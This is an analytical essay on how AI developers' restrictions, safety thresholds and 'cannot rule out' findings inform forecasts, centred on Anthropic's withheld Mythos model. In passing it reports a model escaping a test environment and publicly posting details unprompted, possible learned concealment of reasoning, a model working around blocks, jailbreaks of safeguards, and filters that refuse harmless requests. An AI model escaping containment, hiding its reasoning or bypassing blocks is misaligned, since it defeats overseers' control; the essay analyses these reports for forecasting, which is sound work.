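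Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

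Anthropic said it wanted its customers to have models of this kind eventually, but that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also said its formal safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, so it was not simply following a standing rule.

### Scarce chips, publicity or an unfinished model

Many observers doubted that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised one possible explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to millions of people. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, the company's best public model, which suggests that it needed much more computing power. When Anthropic released a model of this class to the public in June, it admitted that capacity was limited. Subscribers got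 the model for two weeks, after which they would have to pay for each use until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans.

Amodei denied that a shortage of chips had caused the restriction, but his denial is weak evidence because outsiders could not inspect the company's capacity. The form of the restriction is better evidence. A company that was only short of chips could have sold the model to whoever would pay most, including banks, drug companies and software firms with no role in security. Anthropic instead chose its customers by how much other people depended on their software. It also gave them $100 million of free use of a model that it supposedly lacked the chips to run, though that was little more than a day's revenue by then. A shortage of chips probably made the decision easier, but it does not explain who got access.

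There is more evidence for the publicity theory. Anthropic launched the project with a polished website and a list of famous partners, when it could have recruited them quietly and left independent testers to publish the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, notes with some sarcasm in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation leapt afterwards. By June Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

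On the other hand, Anthropic published much that an advertiser would have left out. It disclosed that an early version of the model escaped from a closed test environment when a simulated user told it to try, then posted details of its escape on public websites without being asked. It also disclosed that it had mistakenly let the software that scored the model's answers see its private reasoning during about 8 percent of its training by trial and error, which may have taught the model to hide what it was thinking. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either fact, and neither makes the model more attractive to a bank. Such warnings may also have helped prompt the government's order in June.

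In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with the cynics but finds the cautious rollout plausible. He argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and that the resulting policies also happen to suit the business. If so, outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the motive was safety or profit, since it would look the same either way.

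The last rival explanation is that the model was not ready, but it worked. Several partners had already used it for weeks and could reach it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic did call it a preview, and later tests found that its abilities had changed between versions. But the company lacked a way to stop members of the public from using it to attack computers, and gave that as its reason for withholding it.

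### How much revenue did Anthropic give up?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the best-known argument for taking the restriction seriously. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, which he took as a sign of how useful the previous model had been. Mythos had improved about twice as much as earlier trends predicted, so he reasoned that selling it would probably push the annual figure into the hundreds of billions. He concluded that a company giving up so much money must have thought the danger was real.

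Sceptics reply that Wiblin never shows how to get from $30 billion to hundreds of billions, and that the figure reads like a pitch to investors. Revenue is also a poor measure of value when companies subsidise their customers. Thompson cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude use at list prices. Above all, Wiblin assumes that Anthropic had a finished product it could have sold in April. If it did not, it gave up nothing by announcing the model early and gained a lot of attention.

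The chip shortage weakens Wiblin's argument even if the model was finished. Suppose all of Anthropic's chips were busy and Mythos needed five times as much computing power per token as Opus. Mythos also sold for five times the price, so Anthropic would earn the same per chip from either model and lose no immediate revenue by holding Mythos back. It would still lose some customers to rivals with better public models, but far fewer than Wiblin's figure implies.

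These disagreements matter because the break-even probability depends on the cost of the delay. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If Mythos would have raised annual revenue from $30 billion to $100 billion, a 63-day delay cost about $12 billion in sales. If it would have added only $10 billion a year, the delay cost about $1.7 billion. Suppose Anthropic feared $100 billion in damage, counted all of it as its own loss, and expected the delay to prevent half. The larger cost then implies that Anthropic thought the damage was at least 24 percent likely, while the smaller cost implies only about 3.5 percent. Both percentages are too high because they count lost sales rather than lost profit. Wiblin's argument supports the claim that Anthropic saw a real danger, but not that it thought disaster was likely.

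### What independent testers found

The dispute over motives matters less if outsiders can test the model, and Anthropic let the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) do so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that no defenders were watching its test networks, so the results did not show whether the model could break into a well-protected organisation.

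Soon afterward, a test result seemed to undercut Anthropic's caution. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert exercises, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The difference was within the margin of error and smaller than the gap between AISI's first and second figures for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution had been unnecessary.

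That comparison turned out to use a weaker version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. By then AISI credited GPT-5.5 with 3 successes in 10 on the network attack. With so few attempts, that gap could be chance. If the nine successes had been spread at random across the two models' 20 attempts, Mythos would have got six or more of them nearly one time in five. The industrial simulation adds to the evidence that Mythos was ahead, because no other model had completed it.

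Anthropic's partners had the stronger version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. People who used the first comparison to argue that the restriction was pointless were therefore judging it by a weaker model than the one Anthropic had withheld.

The research group Epoch AI published the most thorough check, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch explained that the two had looked equal because some testers had used the early version of Mythos and several of the older benchmarks had become so easy that both models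 scored near the maximum.

Most of Epoch's benchmarks measure exploitation, the step in which an attacker turns a known flaw into a working attack. Independent evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploitation, and supports it better than the company's most quoted figure did. That figure, which Wiblin repeats, is that Mythos could turn a flaw in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested a copy of the browser without some of its main defences, and nearly all of Mythos' successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos' rate of full success fell to 4.4 percent.

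### Was it better at finding flaws?

Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws, and the evidence for this is mixed. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

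Outside experts have checked some of these counts. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent deserved the high or critical rating, so the model overstated a flaw's severity more often than it reported one that didn't exist.

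None of this shows that Mythos was much better at the task than its predecessors. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use, and organisations that had never searched so hard for flaws would have found many with older models too. When AISLE, a security startup, gave small, freely available models the relevant pieces of code, they recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But much of the work is knowing where to look, so this doesn't show that the models could have found the flaws unaided. XBOW, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, found that Mythos missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. It also found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

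The sharpest test came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, received a report on 6 May after someone with access had Mythos scan about 178,000 lines of the code. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the report listed five security flaws as confirmed. The curl team examined them for several hours and judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", but allowed that it might do better on other code.

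Epoch reads this result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could find. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous 8 to 10 months, so few easy flaws were left. Yet by late May the curl team had confirmed twelve flaws to announce with its next release, only one of which came from Mythos' scan. Security researchers, many of them using other AI tools, were sending in more than one report a day. The team may have learned of some of the twelve before the scan, but a single pass by Mythos seems very unlikely to have found every flaw in the code. Mythos seems to have been excellent at finding flaws, as were several other models.

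An outsider who took Anthropic's announcement at face value in April would have been roughly right about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities but would have overestimated its ability to find them. Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders as much as attackers, while exploiting them mostly helps attackers, so the better-supported claim, about exploitation, also gave Anthropic more reason to withhold the model.

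### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Marcus remarked that a model supposedly too dangerous to release had stopped being dangerous after two months, once Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on". More neutral accounts included the same contrast. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reported that the company had first deemed Mythos too dangerous to release, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

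Anthropic's own statements make the reversal look even more abrupt. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models. On 2 June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had still "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later it announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

Such safeguards take longer than seven days to develop and test. Anthropic later disclosed that it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch and had paid outside testers to spend more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them. Much of that work was probably under way and going well when the company wrote its 2 June statement. An outsider who relied on that statement would have expected a much longer wait.

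However, there is good evidence that the safeguards were real. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests, which did not try to get round the classifiers. The 1,000 hours of paid attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. AISI's researchers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours.

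The safeguards also made Anthropic's product less useful. The classifiers interrupted just under 5 percent of sessions, often over harmless requests, and the company diverted most questions about biology and chemistry because it could not yet separate safe ones from dangerous ones. A company that had invented the danger to attract attention in April would have had little reason to annoy paying customers in June. It would have had a motive to keep a token safeguard for appearances, but not one that cut scientists off from a model it was advertising for scientific research.

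Some of Fable's other limits were more convenient for Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what it expected hackers to do. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which it justified as a defence against misuse, but Thompson suspects the company will eventually train its models on that data. At launch, Anthropic also secretly made Fable less useful to anyone developing a rival language model. It called this a safety measure too, and after criticism agreed to tell users when it happened.

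Fable 5 was also cheaper, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 as equal to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most uses. A model that costs less to run is easier to sell widely, so the lower price suggests that a shortage of computing power was part of the reason for the delay. Because better safeguards and lower running costs arrived together, outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic would have waited with only one of them.

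The strongest reason to doubt that the release refutes the fear is that Anthropic did not release to the public what it had called dangerous. Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, went only to the partners who already had access. It scored somewhat higher than Mythos Preview on Epoch's benchmarks. On one that requires complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 37 percent of the time, Mythos Preview 29 percent and Opus 4.8 17 percent. If Anthropic had decided that the April warning was mistaken, it could have sold Mythos 5 to everyone.

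The release of Fable 5 cannot show whether the harm would have been as severe as Anthropic warned. GPT-5.5 offers a partial test because it was comparable to the early version of Mythos, anyone could buy it, and experts could get past its original safeguards within hours. As of June, no cyber catastrophe had followed, which counts against the most alarming predictions for a model of that strength. It is weaker evidence about the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Defenders had also meanwhile fixed many flaws that attackers might have used, and if such repairs avert the danger, it will look afterwards as if there had never been one.

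### How long before the public had it?

The answer depends on which ability one counts.

| What became available | Date in 2026 | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with safeguards, to everyone | 9 June | 2 months |
| Fable 5 again, after the government's order | 1 July | Nearly 3 months |
| GPT-5.6, which matched Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, to everyone (planned date) | 9 July | 3 months |
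| The latest Mythos model with fewer safeguards, to approved security professionals only | 6 October | 6 months |

For most purposes, such as writing software or analysing documents, the restriction gave outsiders two months' notice of what anyone would soon be able to buy. It accurately signalled that a much stronger model existed, since Fable 5 exceeded every model Anthropic had previously sold to the public. The notice was shorter than many readers of the April announcement must have expected, because the company had said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview. That statement was literally true, but the company released a successor instead.

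The restriction on hacking was still in force six months later, in a milder form. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, all of which included Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not released the full ability to the public, although OpenAI had taken less than three months to announce a model that came close on one measure. On 2 June Anthropic had forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was ahead of that schedule, but it was only one company and the forecast was about many.

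If Epoch is right that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in exploitation, ordinary progress would have produced an equally strong model in about November 2026. Had Anthropic released Fable 5 in June without its hacking safeguards, the public would still have had that ability about five months ahead of the trend, despite the delay. A forecaster in April could therefore have taken the restriction as a sign that progress had jumped ahead, and expected similar public models months earlier than before.

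Forecasters needed to adjust differently for GPT-2. OpenAI's restriction lasted nearly nine months and concerned harms that became common only years later, with other models. Anthropic had already seen its model find and exploit real flaws, and its restriction lasted about two months for most uses. Forecasters can learn about the next few months from restrictions based on such results. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing for the project, also expected the model's lead to be brief: "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb".

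## What do safety thresholds and "cannot rule out" findings say about expected capability?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion, but many other restrictions follow rules that developers wrote before they had the model. An outsider who knows the rule can work out the least the developer must have believed about the model when it restricted it, which is often much less than the announcement seems to imply.

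### How a threshold policy works

Under a threshold policy, a developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises to apply certain safeguards when a model reaches it. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, a commitment it has since dropped. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such policies.

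Until May 2025 Anthropic ran all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds automatic filters and protection against more sophisticated criminals. One trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

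Nobody can test for that ability directly, because doing so would mean watching novices try to build weapons. Developers rely on indirect tests, such as exam questions about viruses, planning exercises and comparisons between people who have the model and people who have only the internet.

Such tests are better at ruling out an ability than at showing that it exists. A model that fails easy questions about viruses is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the harder work. But a model that passes may still be unable to do so, because the novice also has to succeed in a laboratory. As models improve, they pass every test, and the developer can no longer rule the ability out, even though it has no evidence that the ability exists.

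Anthropic has reached this point with AI research. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports its tests and risk judgments, the company concedes that its automated tests can no longer definitively rule out a dramatic acceleration of research. It still publishes the results but no longer relies on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

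### How little "cannot rule out" can imply

In 2025, Anthropic's rule required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic attached no number to that phrase, but suppose a developer turns on safeguards whenever it sees at least a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. An outsider who sees the safeguards go on learns only that the developer puts the chance at 5 percent or more.

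The table shows how this might work for 100 models, if the developer's probabilities are accurate.

| Developer's probability that a model has the ability | Number of models | Number that have it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 40% | 15 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 |

Before any announcement, an outsider should give a model a 14 percent chance of having the ability. The developer switches on safeguards for the 50 models in the lower three rows, and 13.5 of those have the ability, so an announcement raises the chance to 27 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the developer instead waited until it thought a model more likely than not to have the ability, it would restrict only the five models in the last row. An announcement would then raise the chance to 90 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 55.

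Under a cautious rule, an outsider learns much more when the developer leaves its safeguards off than when it applies them. In the example, only one in 100 unrestricted models has the ability, so an outsider who sees no restrictions should lower the estimate from 14 percent to 1 percent. So anyone who trusted Anthropic's judgment could have learned more from its decision in February 2025 not to apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 than from its decision to apply it to the next model.

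### What the companies said when they applied safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tests. Anthropic said it also wanted to practise running the protections before it needed them, a reason unrelated to capability. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

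The protections were also narrow. They blocked help with long chains of weapons-related work, and the filters raised the cost of running the model only moderately. If they cost $20 million and halved the risk of a $100 billion loss, they would break even if the loss had a 0.04 percent chance of happening without them, so the expense doesn't show that Anthropic was seriously worried.

Thirteen months later, in June 2026, Anthropic again found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed a very similar threshold, although this model, Mythos 5, was far stronger than Opus 4. It treated Mythos 5 as having the ability and kept the filters. The evidence came from exercises on paper, some of them very small. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave its users significant help but could not solve the practical obstacles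 their plans ran into.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's policy sets a "High" level in biology and chemistry for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't "say for sure" that the model had this ability but thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

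An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the product performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. The label therefore probably reflected a change in OpenAI's caution, or in what the product could do with its new tools, more than a jump in biological knowledge. A few weeks later, OpenAI gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the same label in almost the same words. Outsiders learned very little from this, because a developer that has restricted one model will nearly always restrict a stronger one.

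A "cannot rule out" finding can be stronger evidence of concern when a company responds with a more expensive precaution. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, it slowed the model's development, which costs a company far more than adding a filter. By the break-even formula, OpenAI probably gave that danger a higher probability, or feared a larger loss, than it did with ChatGPT agent.

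### A threshold that Anthropic has not declared

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for AI research. According to the June system card, a model meets it if Anthropic determines that the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. To judge acceleration, the company looks for a doubling of the pace of progress.

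The weapons rule of 2025 required Anthropic to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold, whereas the research rule treats a model as below the threshold until Anthropic determines that it has crossed. If Anthropic thought there was a 40 percent chance that a model had crossed each threshold, it would add safeguards under the weapons rule but would not declare the research threshold crossed. Outsiders therefore cannot take "not crossed" to mean that Anthropic has ruled out a crossing.

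Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on what has to double. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate at which AI's capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. Five days later it announced Mythos Preview. Its technical staff estimated that the model had made them about four times as productive, which would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity. Anthropic argued that progress had less than doubled, because it rises less than in proportion to researchers' output. If progress grows as productivity to the power of 0.4, a fourfold gain in productivity speeds progress up 1.7 times, and if the power is 0.6, 2.3 times. Progress exactly doubles at a power of 0.5, and nobody knows the true figure precisely. Anthropic said that readers had prompted the clarification and that it did not significantly change the policy.

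In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. In a sample of 886 everyday uses by staff, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 and worked around a block instead of stopping in nine. Anthropic also tracks a combined score from many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.9. Both were about equally far above the long-term trend, and Anthropic concluded that progress was not speeding up further.

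Two months is a short time to see such a change. If the score normally rises one point a month, it would rise two points in two months at the normal pace and four at double that pace. The uncertainty in Mythos 5's score was about four points either way, so the measurement could not reliably distinguish the two. The shortcomings observed in daily use are better evidence, though they bear on whether the model could replace researchers, not on how much it speeds them up.

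In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. By November METR had seen confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

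Anthropic's private view was closer to this than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement fairly summarized the central estimate, but outsiders could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

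In November METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the gain. Because AI may not be responsible for all of it, Anthropic could still be below the threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it only 1.6 times as fast. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that it had not crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes this.

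### Advance warnings as forecasts

Developers sometimes warn that a later model may reach a threshold. Outsiders have trouble scoring these forecasts because most give no date or probability, and a forecast without either can never be plainly wrong. If a company warned about each of ten releases and only one crossed the threshold, it would have correctly anticipated that model, but its other nine warnings would have been false alarms.

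A company that predicts its models will need stricter safeguards also decides whether to apply them, so the prediction can come true without showing that a model has the capability that would require them. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 3.7, it acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need ASL-3. About three months later it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, but it had not determined whether the model had that capability.

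| Warning | What Anthropic declared | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: models after Sonnet 3.7 might need ASL-3 | Applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution | Better scores on some stand-in tests, but no proof that Opus 4 had the ability |
| February 2026: confidently ruling out the automated-research threshold was becoming harder | Had declared no model past it by November 2026 | METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold |
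| June 2026: Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel weapons, but this was a "much less clear" judgment than before | Kept later models below it, including Mythos 5.2 in November | Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 |

Only the first warning led to a declaration. The second was vague but may have been the most useful to forecasters. Anthropic said in February that it could no longer comfortably rule out rapid automation, and METR's later findings suggest that the threshold was close. An outsider who waited for the company to declare the threshold crossed would have missed this sign.

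The third warning concerns models that could substitute for the few world-class experts able to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Progress has continued, though less dramatically. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. They rated none of the reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Without an answer, a forecaster can't use the rising numbers to predict when the decision would change.

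Anthropic has also changed what it measures. It adopted five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. It revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, two weeks before judging that Mythos 5 fell short of it. Anthropic said the change was meant to match the real danger more closely. A better definition can be worth having, but outsiders cannot directly compare "not crossed" in February with "not crossed" in June.

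Anthropic's early attempt at formal forecasting did not last. The first version of its policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods and had relied on rough predictions instead, so its later warnings are better read as informed impressions than as calculations.

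### When no threshold required the restriction

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability, which none of the thresholds in the company's policy covered. The thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models that might act against their users' interests. The June system card treats hacking in a separate chapter. Outsiders who tracked only the thresholds would have missed one of the year's largest jumps in capability.

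A threshold can cover only a danger that somebody named in advance. OpenAI could invoke its policy over Astra because the policy named hacking. The number of thresholds a company's models have crossed therefore depends as much on which dangers the company listed as on what the models can do.

In June Anthropic also took more precautions in biology than its thresholds required. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but still added filters that kept Fable 5's users from its most advanced biological abilities. The company thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances. Outsiders who read only the verdict "not crossed" would have underestimated the company's concern, which the filters reflected better.

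### Fable 5's limits on building language models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on using it to develop language models. These covered tasks such as building systems that train a model on vast amounts of text, running that training across many machines, and designing AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted by Stratechery, Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. On 11 June, two days after the launch, it replaced the hidden limits with a visible hand-off to the weaker Opus 4.8.

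Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 might speed up AI development, and in particular help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Critics saw self-interest in this position. Thompson concluded in Stratechery that Anthropic does not think anyone else should be making such models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the filters on hacking and biology as intellectually consistent but called the limits on AI development the "damaging part of the safety story".

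The details don't establish why Anthropic imposed the limits. Hiding them would waste rivals' time, which would help Anthropic compete, but it would also make them harder to evade and so more effective as a safety measure. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the limits partly enforced a commercial rule. The company placed no such limits on its own staff, who used Mythos 5 extensively in their research. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of faster progress in general. It fits better with a fear of what rivals would do, but outsiders could not easily tell a sincere worry about rivals' safeguards from a wish to stay ahead of them.

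What Anthropic let METR publish in November is ambiguous in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and they also protect the public if rivals are careless.

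The motive matters less to a forecaster here than usual, because a safety motive and a commercial one both imply that Anthropic thought Fable 5 was useful for building language models. A company gains little by denying competitors a tool that would not help them.

The limits cost so little that they do not imply Anthropic thought the model was very useful. If revenue follows traffic, limits on 0.03 percent of traffic put at risk $9 million of the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in April, and many of the affected customers would have kept paying for answers from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic feared losing $10 billion to a rival that it had helped, and expected the limits to prevent half of that loss, it would have broken even if the loss had a probability of about 0.2 percent.

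Anthropic's explanation was more informative than the limits themselves. In the original system card, it attributed them to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The company removed that phrase from the revised version but largely kept the rest of its reasoning. Elsewhere in the system card, it reported that it had not seen AI double the pace of its progress. Both statements can be true, since models can speed up research by much less than a factor of two. A reader who noticed the phrase in June had good reason to expect the kind of acceleration that METR reported five months later, but no basis for estimating its size.

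## Does a lack of restraint show that insiders expect little?

Anthropic wrote in June that its recent models were accelerating their own development, and it kept building new ones. Sceptics think such persistence reveals more about what a company expects than any warning does. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all saying that AI was moving too fast, yet *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) observes that each company was still building what it said it feared. The White House's science adviser answered that companies which think their products are dangerous are free to stop. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treats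 the companies' warnings as a bluff.

Anyone who calls the warnings a bluff is making an argument like this:

- People who expected their technology to become dangerous would stop building it.
- The AI companies have not stopped.
- So the AI companies do not expect their technology to become dangerous.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a company might expect AI to become extraordinarily capable and still think it can make the technology safe.

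### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to keep building a powerful model. The market is worth $100 billion. The companies split it if both continue, and one takes all of it if the other stops. A disaster would cost each company $500 billion, whichever of them caused it. Both put the probability of disaster at 20 percent if both continue, 16 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does. One company's withdrawal lowers the risk only a little because the other will build much the same model.

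The table gives A's expected result first and B's second.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −80, 20 |
| **A continues** | 20, −80 | −50, −50 |

If both companies continue, each earns 50 and expects to lose 100, which is 20 percent of 500. If only one continues, it earns 100 and expects to lose 80. The other earns nothing and still expects to lose 80, because a disaster caused by its rival would harm it too.

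If B stops, A gets 20 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −50 by continuing and −80 by stopping. A therefore continues whatever B does, and so does B, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies. In the example, neither company stops, even though both expect a one in five chance of disaster.

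Some evidence supports the assumption that one company's withdrawal changes little. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, the department cut its use of Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

### What continuing does reveal

A company's decision to continue still implies an upper bound on the danger it expects, which the break-even formula gives. If A stops while B continues, A gives up 50 in sales and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 500. Stopping is worthwhile only if A puts the probability of disaster at least at 50/(0.2 × 500), or 50 percent. The table applies the same formula to other choices, assuming that one company's withdrawal removes a fifth of the risk.

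| What the company declined to do | Sales it would have given up | Share of the risk it would have removed | Its probability of disaster is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop while its rival continued | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| Stop after its rival had stopped | 100 | 80% | 25% |
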